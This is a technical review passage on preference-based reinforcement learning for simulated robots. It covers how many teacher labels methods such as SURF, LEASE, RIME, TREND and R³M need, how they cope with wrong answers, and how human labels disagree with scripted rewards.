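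The number of labels seems to matter more with IQL. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels, while LEASE scored 55.9 with 100. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the scores were 91.0 and 60.2. Liu and colleagues took the 2,000-label results from an earlier paper, so part of the gap could come from different settings. They attribute LEASE's lower scores to the narrow range of behaviour in the expert recordings, which also narrows the range of simulated clips that LEASE learns from. They tested IQL with 20 labels only on Adroit, not on these two datasets, where the effect of a label shortage would have been easiest to see.

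The number of labels that is enough in one study may not be enough in another. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 56.0 with 100 labels in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 89.1 with ten labels in Luu and colleagues'. The 100 labels came from people and the ten came from a script, and the two studies trained their reward models differently.

### The score with no labels at all

An offline score of 100 with ten labels doesn't show that the labels helped if the same algorithm scores 100 with none. Luu and colleagues ran this control, with every reward set to zero, on all eight of their datasets. The table gives the control's score, then how many points above or below it each other policy scored. SURF, VOTP and the ordinary reward model each had ten true labels, and every policy was trained with IQL.

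| Dataset | Score with zero reward | True reward | Ten labels alone | SURF | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | +59.5 | +8.5 | −18.7 | +63.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | +50.9 | +35.5 | +11.9 | +52.1 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 19.4 | +53.2 | +13.0 | +45.5 | +46.9 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 100.7 | +9.2 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +7.4 |
| Door Open | 59.6 | +19.6 | −22.8 | +14.8 | +24.4 |
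| Drawer Open | 61.0 | +22.2 | −25.0 | −3.4 | +10.2 |
| Plate Slide | 38.4 | +17.6 | −23.2 | −15.2 | +19.2 |
| Sweep Into | 46.6 | +19.0 | −10.6 | −5.8 | +11.0 |
| Average | 50.9 | +31.4 | −2.7 | +4.0 | +29.3 |

On walker2d-medium-expert, the policy scores 100.7 with no reward and 109.9 with the true reward. Labels can add only about nine points, so results on this dataset can't show that ten labels are enough.

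SURF clearly outperformed the control policy, which used no labels, on only two of the eight datasets, walker2d-medium-replay and Door Open. It beat training on the ten labels alone on all four Meta-World tasks, but on three of them it scored below the control. The difference on Drawer Open is well within the variation between runs, but on Plate Slide SURF succeeded 23.2% of the time and the control 38.4%.

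VOTP beat the control on all eight datasets. Its margins on Drawer Open and walker2d-medium-expert are small compared with the spread between runs, but the other six are fairly reliable. LiRE, which uses ranked lists, beat the control on seven datasets and almost tied with it on Plate Slide. Flow-to-Better beat the control on five. *Inverse Preference Learning*, which trains action values directly on the labels, beat the control on only one. Ten labels can therefore be enough on these datasets, but only with certain methods.

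On Meta-World, an ordinary reward model needs 1,000 labels to match the true reward, but some of those labels only bring it up to the level of the control. A method can therefore look efficient simply because it doesn't start out below the control.

Luu and colleagues also tried two other useless rewards, a random number between 0 and 1 for every step and the true reward with its sign reversed. On the two medium-replay datasets, random rewards gave scores of 48.2 for the hopper and 47.3 for the walker, while ten labels alone gave 36.5 and 32.4. On Meta-World, policies trained on ten labels succeeded 31.0% of the time on average, slightly less than the 34.2% for those trained on the reversed reward. VOTP beat both controls on all eight datasets.

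A learned reward can do more harm than random numbers because its errors are consistent, whereas random rewards partly cancel over many steps. If a reward model gives too high a reward every time the gripper hovers beside the drawer handle, the policy learns to hover. The scale of the reward may also matter, because large learned rewards can make IQL copy only a few actions.

### Why useless rewards can work offline

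Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found good policies from wrong rewards with five offline algorithms, on dozens of D4RL and Meta-World datasets. They trace the effect to a combination of cautious algorithms and favourable recordings. Offline algorithms avoid actions that could lead to situations missing from the data. In effect, the policy solves

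$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where *V* is the expected discounted total, *r̃* is the reward supplied, right or wrong, and the cost *c* is 1 for any state and action outside the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint means that the policy must stay within the recorded behaviour for the whole run. If every way of doing so performs well, the reward has little left to decide.

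Recordings often have this property because researchers collect them from competent policies or stop recording after a failure. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues ended a recording when the agent touched lava, and the longest recordings were those that reached the goal. An offline algorithm learned to reach the goal whether the rewards were zero, random or reversed, but plain imitation of the data failed.

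IQL with zero reward copies the recordings, and in Luu and colleagues' experiments it scored within six points of plain imitation on all eight datasets. Random rewards probably helped on the hopper's medium-replay data because they were positive, so the hopper collected more reward the longer it stayed upright.

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, so that researchers can separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. In online learning, the robot explores beyond any fixed set of recordings, so the reward has to be right there too. The objection to SURF's ten-label offline result, that the data may explain it better than the labels do, therefore doesn't apply in the same way to its online result with 400 labels on Window Open.

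### What sets the minimum

No study has shown a minimum number of labels that holds for all tasks. One reason is that rewards differ in complexity. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, give a formula for this in a particular kind of offline method. They first train a network without labels to describe states by features that capture where behaviour leads in the long run. They then treat a task's reward as a weighted sum of *d* such features. The teacher's answers have to determine only those weights, typically a few hundred numbers, instead of a whole reward network. With *n* labelled pairs, the policy's shortfall is at most on the order of

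$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The constant λ keeps the estimate stable, and ε is the error left from training without labels. If a task needs twice as many features, the teacher has to give twice as many labels to keep *d*/*n* the same.

The quantity λ_min measures how well the labelled pairs cover the features. It is close to zero if there is some respect in which the two clips in a pair hardly ever differ. If no pair contrasts a fall with steady walking, for example, more pairs of the same kind won't teach the model about falling. Liu and colleagues' theory for LEASE also ties the number of labels to the complexity of the reward and the match between data and policy, but the flaw in its proof means it can't be used to calculate how many labels are enough.

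Even a reward with a very simple formula, such as one point for an open door, can need many labels if few clips show the door opening. Suppose 5% of the recorded clips show a successful attempt and the algorithm draws pairs at random. A pair then contrasts a success with a failure 9.5% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that ten labels include no such pair. With 50 labels, the chance falls below 1%. If half the clips show success, as they might when half the data comes from an expert, the chance is only 0.1% with ten labels.

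Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL because methods can learn good policies from it without a useful reward. Their locomotion data came from a policy that explored in search of novelty rather than to complete any task, and they gave each method 2,000 scripted labels. LiRE, which had averaged 83.2 out of about 100 on D4RL with ten labels, scored only 199 out of 1,000 on Walker-walk. Four other existing offline methods scored between 214 and 220, while Yang and colleagues' own method scored 962. Without scores for the existing methods trained with the true reward, it is unclear whether they needed more labels or couldn't learn from such data. Either way, results with ten labels on D4RL are a poor guide to how many labels a robot needs when its recordings don't already show the task.

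Extra labels also can't make up for behaviour missing from the recordings. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point mass to reach goals in a maze of four rooms, again with 2,000 labels per goal. Their method scored 927 for the goal in the top-left room, where every run starts, but only 6 for the goal in the bottom-right room, which the recordings rarely visit. The best of the other methods scored 78 for the bottom-right goal.

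In another experiment, Yang and colleagues cut the number of labels from 2,000 to 200, and their method's average score on four Quadruped tasks fell by only about 10%. But the 2,000 labelled pairs all came from 400 short clips, so each clip appeared in ten pairs on average. If the smaller set was a random sample, its 200 pairs still included about 250 of the 400 clips, so cutting the labels by 90% reduced the variety of behaviour that the teacher judged by less than 40%.

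The number of labels needed also depends on whether new ones arrive during training. In offline training, a set of ten labels has to cover every distinction the policy will need. A teacher who labels online can correct mistakes as they appear, but has to keep answering as the behaviour changes. Early questions might compare standing with falling, and later ones a smooth walk with a limp. When SURF had 100 labels for Walker-walk, its teacher answered ten questions every 20,000 steps and finished after about 200,000 steps, so no new labels could correct the reward after that.

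## When some of the teacher's answers are wrong

Most of the results so far come from scripted teachers that never give a wrong answer. A person who answers 100 questions might get ten wrong, and pseudo-labelling can copy those mistakes into many more training pairs. The screen that Liu and colleagues built for LEASE doesn't prevent this, because it tests only the labels that the model assigns.

### Five imperfect teachers

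Lee and colleagues wrote five imperfect teachers for B-Pref, each with one departure from the error-free script. Given two clips of *H* steps, the program may skip the question or declare a tie. Otherwise it picks σ¹ with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\bigr)}{\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}} \exp\bigl(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\bigr)}$$

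where *r* is the true reward. A very large β always picks the clip with the higher total, and β = 0 is a coin toss. With γ = 1 all steps count equally, while a smaller γ gives the later steps more weight.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting | Human habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Replaces the right answer *y* with 1 − *y*, with probability ε | ε = 0.1 | Accidental slips |
| Stochastic | Draws the answer from the formula | β = 1 | Wavering between similar clips |
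| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below δ | δ adapts | Refusing to compare two clips that both lack the wanted behaviour |
| Equal | Answers 0.5 if the totals differ by less than δ | δ adapts | Calling a near-tie a tie |
| Myopic | Compares totals that favour later steps | γ = 0.9 | Remembering the end of a clip best |

The threshold δ is a tenth of the total reward the current policy averages over the length of a clip. If a policy averages 0.6 per step, its total over a 50-step clip is about 30, so δ is 3. The myopic teacher gives the last ten of 50 steps 65% of the weight.

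The stochastic and mistake teachers both give wrong answers, but on different pairs. The stochastic teacher picks the worse clip 12% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 2, and less than 0.1% of the time when they differ by 7. The mistake teacher is wrong on 10% of pairs, however obvious the answer is. *Residual Reward Models* points out that no reward function can explain such labels. Suppose the teacher picks B over A 90% of the time and C over B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each preference implies a reward gap of 2.2, so the gap between C and A should be 4.4 and the teacher should pick C over A 98.8% of the time. The mistake teacher still picks C only 90% of the time.

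In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE often did badly with these two teachers. Skipped questions and ties were harmless, and on Quadruped-walk they gave better results than the error-free script did. This may be because forcing the teacher to choose between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted totals too far apart.

### A limit on justified confidence

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the teacher gives the predicted answer, for example 90% of the time on pairs where it assigns a probability of 0.9. If the teacher errs at random on 10% of pairs, even a predictor using the true reward could predict only 90% of the answers correctly. A calibrated predictor's probabilities therefore never exceed 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the summed rewards. The limit is 0.8 with 20% errors and 0.7 with 30%.

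SURF's usual threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6. With 10% errors, a calibrated predictor would never reach that threshold, so SURF accepts a pair only when the model is overconfident about the teacher's answer. The pseudo-label may still be right, because an overconfident model can rank the two clips correctly. But the threshold selects the pairs on which the model is most overconfident. A calibrated predictor could reach LEASE's locomotion threshold of 0.85 with 10% errors, but not with 20%.

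For example, a network might be trained on 100 labels, ten of them wrong, and give every pair the same gap in favour of the truly better clip. At a gap of 2.2, the 90 right labels each push the gap wider with a slope of 0.1, and the ten wrong ones each push it back with a slope of 0.9. Both sides total 9, so they balance. The average loss is 0.33, and the predictor is calibrated.

Training can lower the loss further because the network can tell the pairs apart. The connections between its three layers of 256 units hold about 131,000 weights, far more than it needs to recognise the ten wrongly labelled pairs by incidental details such as the robot's starting pose. If it reverses its ranking of those ten and widens every gap to 4.6, the average loss falls to 0.01. The network has then memorised the wrong labels, and its confidence is 0.99 on all 100 pairs.

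The model can then give wrong pseudo-labels, with high confidence, to new pairs that resemble those ten. With a budget of 100 labels, SURF draws 10,000 unlabelled pairs. If the memorised mistakes lead to wrong pseudo-labels for a tenth of them, the model trains on 1,000 errors. Temporal cropping also copies each mistake, since every shortened version of a pair keeps the wrong label.

Softening the labels doesn't solve the problem, since a softened wrong label still pushes the reward model toward the wrong ranking. Lee and colleagues replaced labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 when training PEBBLE on Walker-walk with 500 labels from the mistake teacher, and found only marginal gains.

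### SURF and PEBBLE with a mistaken teacher

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran both methods with the mistake teacher at five error rates from 10% to 30%. They kept SURF's original thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999. The table shows averages over all five error rates, with ten runs at each, and includes their own method, also called RIME.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
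| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 42% |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, and it was the worst of the five preference-based methods compared on the three locomotion tasks. The differences on Button Press and Sweep Into are small compared with the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues observe that some label-saving methods match or beat PEBBLE when errors are rare but become ineffective as errors increase.

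They didn't report SURF's scores with an error-free teacher, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the deficit comes from the teacher's mistakes. But in the error-free rerun by Metcalf and colleagues, SURF with 500 or 10,000 labels matched or beat PEBBLE on four of these tasks, all but Cheetah-run and Hammer (which they didn't test). This reversal suggests that wrong answers hurt SURF more than PEBBLE.

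Longer training, as well as pseudo-labels, may have hurt SURF. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so a model trained for longer is more likely to memorise the teacher's mistakes. On Walker-walk, where SURF fell furthest behind, its published commands train the reward model for much longer than PEBBLE's do. If Cheng and colleagues kept that setting, it could explain part of the gap.

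The averages also hide how quickly errors do damage, because the teacher gave more answers at higher error rates. On Hammer, the budget rose from 20,000 labels to 80,000 at 30% errors, which would take a person between 67 and 111 hours. Cheng and colleagues ran a separate test of PEBBLE and RIME with fixed budgets:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE at 10%, 20%, 30% errors | RIME at 10%, 20%, 30% errors |
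|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 749, 490, 230 | 909, 806, 493 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 292, 171, 125 | 484, 400, 117 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 93%, 22%, 18% | 100%, 92%, 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37%, 20%, 16% | 47%, 41%, 2% |

PEBBLE lost most of its success on Button Press when the teacher's error rate rose from 10% to 20%. RIME did far better at 20%, but at 30% it had no advantage on Quadruped-walk or Hammer.

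### How RIME filters answers

RIME builds on PEBBLE and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each answer with the reward model's prediction. For a label of 0 or 1, this divergence is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the teacher's answer. At each update of the reward model, RIME sorts all the answers collected so far.

1. It keeps an answer if the divergence is below a lower threshold.
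2. It flips an answer, so that the other clip wins, if the divergence is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9. This happens when *P* is below 0.001.
3. It leaves out the answers in between, though they can return at a later update.

The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here ρ is the largest divergence among the labels RIME last trained on, and *s* is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight β*ₜ* falls from 3 to 1, so the filter is lenient at first, when the model has learned little.

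The first two terms come from a lower bound on the loss of a wrong answer. If no correct answer has a loss above ρ, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.2, correct answers get a probability of at least 0.82 and wrong ones at most 0.18, so a wrong answer has a loss of at least 1.7.

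This separates right answers from wrong ones only while ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), so the model must already rank every correctly answered pair the right way. With ρ = 1, a wrong answer could have a loss as low as 0.46 and a right one could have a loss as high as 1, so no threshold could separate them.

RIME's other component is a warm start. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, RIME trains the reward model to predict the bonus that the policy earns for reaching unfamiliar states. It also keeps the value network, which PEBBLE resets. The warm start gives the filter a better initial model and prevents much of the drop in performance when the policy switches to the learned reward.

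Cheng and colleagues removed the components one at a time at 30% errors, with 1,000 labels for Walker-walk and 20,000 for Button Press:

| Version | Walker-walk | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| RIME without the warm start | 457 | 65% |
| RIME without the lower threshold | 492 | 35% |
| RIME without flipping | 693 | 51% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% |

The lower threshold matters a lot on both tasks, and the warm start matters most on Walker-walk, which has fewer labels. The benefit of flipping is less certain, because it added 48 points on Walker-walk, where the standard deviations were about 150 over five runs.

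A simpler filter, which drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the largest losses, reached 74% on Button Press but only 572 on Walker-walk. The 30% limit matched the true error rate in this test, which an engineer wouldn't normally know. Softened labels again made little difference, with 425 on Walker-walk and 28% on Button Press.

More labels help RIME, but the gain can be small when nearly half of them are wrong. At 30% errors, doubling the budget raised its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%. At 45% errors on Walker-walk, ten times as many labels raised its return only from 164 to 313. Random answers are wrong half the time, so errors near 50% leave almost nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues likewise found that scores on four Quadruped tasks fell as the error rate approached 50%, and that their method lost much of its lead.

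### When the surprising answer is right

RIME removes or flips the answers to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability. These answers would change the model most, and they include corrections of the model's errors as well as the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to score fast driving highly and is then given its first clip of a car hitting a pedestrian. The teacher prefers the other clip, but the model scores the collision higher by 8, which gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.0003. RIME flips the answer and trains the model to score the collision above the other clip. If the teacher rejects another collision, RIME may flip that answer too.

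A flip amounts to a pseudo-label that overrules the teacher, and the confidence it requires, 0.999, is SURF's strictest threshold. Whether it is a good bet depends on who errs more often. Suppose the model is right on a fraction *a* of the pairs that it ranks this confidently, and the teacher independently errs on a fraction ε. When they disagree, the teacher is probably wrong only if

$$a\,\varepsilon > (1-a)(1-\varepsilon), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \varepsilon > 1-a$$

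If the model really is right 99.9% of the time, flipping the teacher's answer will probably correct it, even if the teacher is careful. But in LEASE's tests, only about 87% of the pseudo-labels that passed a threshold of 0.95 were right. At that accuracy, if the teacher errs on 10% of pairs, 57% of the flips would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the teacher errs on 30%, 26% would. Flipping therefore makes more sense when the teacher is careless, but an engineer rarely knows how often the teacher or the model is wrong.

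Dropping an answer that the model gives a low probability is safer than flipping it, but it can still leave the model's own mistakes uncorrected. By the end of training, RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker-walk, so it kept only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.38. On Button Press, the threshold settled at 0.71, for a minimum probability of 0.49, so the model was learning almost entirely from answers that matched its own ranking.

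The filter also relies on wrong answers having high losses, which is likely when errors are random. If a teacher always misjudges the same kind of behaviour, the model can learn that pattern as easily as it learns the task. The wrong answers then have small losses, and the filter keeps them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested errors that depend on features of the behaviour, on how similar two clips are, or on how far apart their rewards are. Some of these errors severely reduced the performance of a leading noise-robust method, and in most settings a method with no protection against wrong answers did better.

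Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the skip, equal and myopic teachers. With the myopic teacher, it scored 952 on Walker-walk against PEBBLE's 763. It also scored higher with an error-free teacher, 959 against 877, so wrong answers don't explain all of its advantage. They didn't report results for B-Pref's stochastic teacher.

### Three models that choose labels for one another

A model that filters its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by having three reward models select labels for each other. The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. In each batch, every model ranks the teacher's answers by its own loss and passes the 60% with the smallest losses to the next model, with the third passing its selection to the first.

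TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, and an imitation loss keeps it close to them during later training. The demonstrations contain no preference errors, but they mainly help the policy and don't correct the reward model's labels.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer, with random errors in 20%, 30% or 40% of the teacher's answers and five runs each. When 40% of the answers were wrong, TREND still succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME received the same demonstrations but did worse at every error rate.

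When 40% of the teacher's answers were wrong on Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely. Using three models to select labels raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without label selection prevented total failure but didn't produce good performance. On Hammer, models that selected their own labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that selected labels for each other, which supports having the models exchange labels.

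When 40% of all answers on Hammer were wrong, about 80% of those used for training were right. Out of 100 answers, TREND would keep 60, of which about 48 would be right and 12 wrong, and discard about 12 right and 28 wrong ones. If only 20 of the 100 were wrong, keeping 60 would mean discarding at least 20 right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the selection rate to the expected share of right answers, which again requires an estimate of the error rate.

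They also replaced the script with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 vision-language model far less capable than current ones. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of its answers were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for an existing method given one demonstration. These errors are a harder test than random flips because they are a model's actual misjudgements. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the answers were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

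### Treating wrong answers as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't drop or flip any answers. Their method, R³M (unrelated to the image network R3M), gives each answer *i* its own correction δᵢ, which can account for a mistake without changing the reward. If Δᵢ is the predicted total of the clip the teacher chose minus that of the other clip, the loss is

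$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta_i + \delta_i)}} + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty λ keeps most corrections at zero. For a given reward model, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\bigl\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - \Delta_i,\; 0\bigr\}$$

so computing it takes almost no extra time. With λ = 0.1, the correction is zero whenever Δᵢ is above 2.2. If the model ranks the chosen clip 5 points lower, the correction is 7.2. The slope of the loss then falls from 0.993 to 0.1, and in general it can't exceed λ. A surprising answer still pushes the model in the teacher's direction, but with limited force. Several answers about collisions could therefore add up and correct the reward, whereas RIME might flip each of them.

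In the example with 90 right labels and ten wrong ones, the ordinary loss balanced at a gap of 2.2. With λ = 0.1, the wrong labels reduce the gap much less, and the balance moves to 4.5, or a probability of 0.989. The model can then be nearly as confident about the true preference as it would be without errors.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong answers grows more slowly than the total. With *k* wrong answers out of *n*, their error bound contains a term proportional to *k*/*n*. If a teacher errs on a fixed 10% of pairs, that term doesn't shrink as labels are added, so the guarantee doesn't cover B-Pref's mistake teacher. The proof also covers only single decisions, not long runs of behaviour.

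The tests covered three simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. A score of 1 means performance equal to training on the true reward. In the harshest test, the scripted teacher gave wrong answers on the pairs with the largest reward differences, where the right answer is most obvious.

| Task | Ordinary loss at 6%, 12.5%, 25% errors | R³M at 6%, 12.5%, 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.84, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.21 |
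| Ant | 0.88, 0.75, 0.21 | 0.92, 0.82, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.19, 0.16 |

R³M did better than the ordinary loss in eight of these nine conditions, but neither worked well when 25% of the teacher's answers were wrong. Inconsistent answers on close pairs did much less harm, although the two kinds of teacher may have made different numbers of errors. With the noisiest stochastic teacher, HalfCheetah scored 0.79 with the ordinary loss and 0.89 with R³M.

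The comparison probably favours R³M somewhat. Bukharin and colleagues chose each method's settings by the policy's performance, and R³M had an extra setting, λ, with nine possible values. In the table's tests, the teacher compared single steps instead of clips, so the results may not carry over to 50-step segments.

### Combining the defences with pseudo-labels

None of these three works added pseudo-labels for unlabelled pairs, and RIME used SURF only as a baseline. In STRAPPER, Kang and colleagues combined pseudo-labels with a loss designed to handle wrong labels, but their scripted teacher made no mistakes.

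In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) tested SURF with random numbers added to the robot's inputs. They trained the reward model to ignore these numbers by repeatedly removing and regrowing its input connections. This training improved SURF, but the study explicitly excluded mistakes by the teacher.

R³M looks the easiest of the three to combine with SURF, because it changes only the loss on the teacher's answers. SURF's threshold of 0.99 might need adjusting, since the balance in the example, 0.989, is just below it. Combining SURF with RIME is riskier because the same reward model would filter the teacher's answers and label the pairs the teacher hasn't labeled. If the model were confidently wrong, it could discard answers that contradict its mistake and add pseudo-labels that repeat it.

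## Results with people's answers and on real robots

Park and colleagues took every preference label for SURF from a scripted teacher, so their experiments don't show whether the method saves a person any effort. When Luu and colleagues later gave SURF ten human answers on a hopper dataset, its pseudo-labels made the policy much worse. Other researchers have trained robots on human answers, but few compared training with and without pseudo-labels on the same answers.

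### Who has supplied human labels

The most widely used human labels come from Kim and colleagues, who judged the clips themselves. They trained policies with IQL on 12 datasets, eight times each, and compared the true reward with three reward models trained on the same human answers. The ordinary model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The recurrent model also uses information from earlier steps to score each step. Their Preference Transformer uses earlier steps too, and gives some steps more weight than others.

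| Tasks (four datasets each) | True reward | Ordinary model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the mazes, training with the ordinary reward model gave only about a third of the score that training with the true reward gave. The Preference Transformer did much better with the same human answers, so they held more information than the ordinary model could extract. SURF and LEASE both use the ordinary model to assign pseudo-labels, so on tasks like these mazes they would probably copy its errors into the labels of thousands of new pairs.

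Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a labelling website and used it to gather a much larger collection of feedback from crowd workers, covering about 15 million steps of behaviour across 30 tasks. They then filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones, so the published labels are probably cleaner than what a new user would get from a crowd. The collection includes 2,000 comparisons for each locomotion dataset.

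Choi and colleagues released a smaller set of 200 human comparisons for a robot arm that presses a button from above. With those labels, their ranked-list method, LiRE, succeeded 70.0% of the time, and Yang and colleagues' method succeeded 71.2% of the time.

### How often people contradict the written reward

Yang and colleagues compared human labels with the simulator's reward on two datasets, pen-human and pen-cloned, in which a simulated hand twirls a pen. Each has 100 labelled pairs from Kim and colleagues' collection. The labels contradicted the reward for 60% of the pairs in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned. Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy.

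Cheng and colleagues found less disagreement when they tested with people RIME, their method for filtering out a teacher's mistakes. They recruited five students from unrelated subjects who knew nothing about robotics, and told them only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. The students gave 100 answers in batches of ten. Nearly 40% of those answers contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task.

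The largest measurement comes from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), which trained a quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Of these, 76 were ties, and 561 of the other 924 (60.7%) matched a reward that the same person had written by hand.

| Task | Who answered | Answers compared | Share contradicting the reward | 95% range |
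|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human | Researchers | 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Pen-cloned | Researchers | 100 | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| Backflip | Five students | 100 | Nearly 40% | 30% to 50% |
| Drone loop | The reward's author | 924 | 39% | 36% to 42% |

The last column accounts only for the limited number of answers. Random labels would contradict the reward on half the pairs on average, so the pen labels might contain no information about the simulator's reward. The drone labels agree with the reward only modestly more often than chance.

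### Error or a different idea of good behaviour

Across both pen datasets, about 115 of 200 answers contradicted the reward. If people shared the reward's aim and made only occasional mistakes, they would contradict it on fewer than half the pairs. A rate above 50% must come from either chance or a consistent preference for something the reward doesn't measure. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of such a preference. The rate would also be inflated if the count treated pairs that people called equal as contradictions.

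Yang and colleagues think the labels are noise, and they cite their test of randomly flipped labels on a simulated four-legged robot as support. That test shows that random errors near 50% do harm, but not that the people who judged the pen clips answered at random.

The policies' scores don't settle the question either. On pen-human, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2, measured by the simulator's own reward, with the human labels, most of which contradicted that reward. Liu and colleagues got 67.3 from IQL with 100 scripted labels, which always agree with the reward. The two methods differ, but their scores are close, so the recordings may matter more here than the labels.

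The backflip trial gives a stronger reason to doubt that disagreement is mostly random error. If each answer had a 40% chance of being wrong at random, it would carry only about 0.03 bits of information. All 100 answers would then carry about 3 bits, as much as three reliable answers to questions with two equally likely answers. Yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from them and did significantly better than PEBBLE. The students were probably right about the pairs that mattered most, such as a flip against a fall, and disagreed with the reward on closer ones.

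The drone annotator knew exactly what the reward was meant to capture, so inexperience can't explain the disagreement. The reward has terms for moving around a circle, staying in one plane and avoiding jerky commands. Merk and colleagues argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which these terms don't fully describe. They also point out that a viewer can't see how much energy the drone uses or what commands it receives, and that the camera angle affects how a loop looks.

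Asking the same questions twice would help separate the two explanations. If the drone annotator shared the reward's aim but erred at random on 39% of pairs, the two rounds of answers would match only 52% of the time (0.61² + 0.39²). A person with a settled preference that differs from the reward would repeat most answers. Asking several people the same questions would show whether they share that preference, but Merk and colleagues leave such a study to future work.

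If a person consistently prefers smooth loops to fast ones, pseudo-labels that extend this preference to new clips are correct for that person, even if a script marks them as wrong. If the person's answers are random errors, pseudo-labels spread the errors to new clips. Measuring accuracy against the simulator's reward doesn't distinguish these cases, and a policy that pleases the person may also score lower on that reward.

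### Crowd-sourced answers with pseudo-labels

LEASE has the broadest test of pseudo-labels on human answers. Liu and colleagues used the first 100 of the 2,000 crowd-sourced labels for each of six locomotion datasets. They trained policies with and without pseudo-labels, using two offline algorithms and three runs each. They took the results for all 2,000 labels from the earlier *Uni-RLHF* work.

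| Algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |

With CQL, pseudo-labels appear to replace 1,900 human answers, but more than two thirds of the gain comes from one dataset, walker2d-medium-expert, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6. The average on the other five datasets rose by only 1.9 points, from 55.7 to 57.6.

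Even the large gain is uncertain, because the standard deviation across three runs was 18.1. For example, two runs near 109 and one near 78 would produce almost exactly this average and spread, which would mean that LEASE helped a great deal in two runs and not at all in the third.

With IQL, LEASE closed less than a tenth of the gap between training on 100 labels and training on 2,000. Its six IQL scores average 66.0, slightly less than the printed 66.4, so the gain over training on 100 labels alone was 0.9 points. IQL benefited from more human answers on these datasets, and the pseudo-labels were not an adequate substitute for them.

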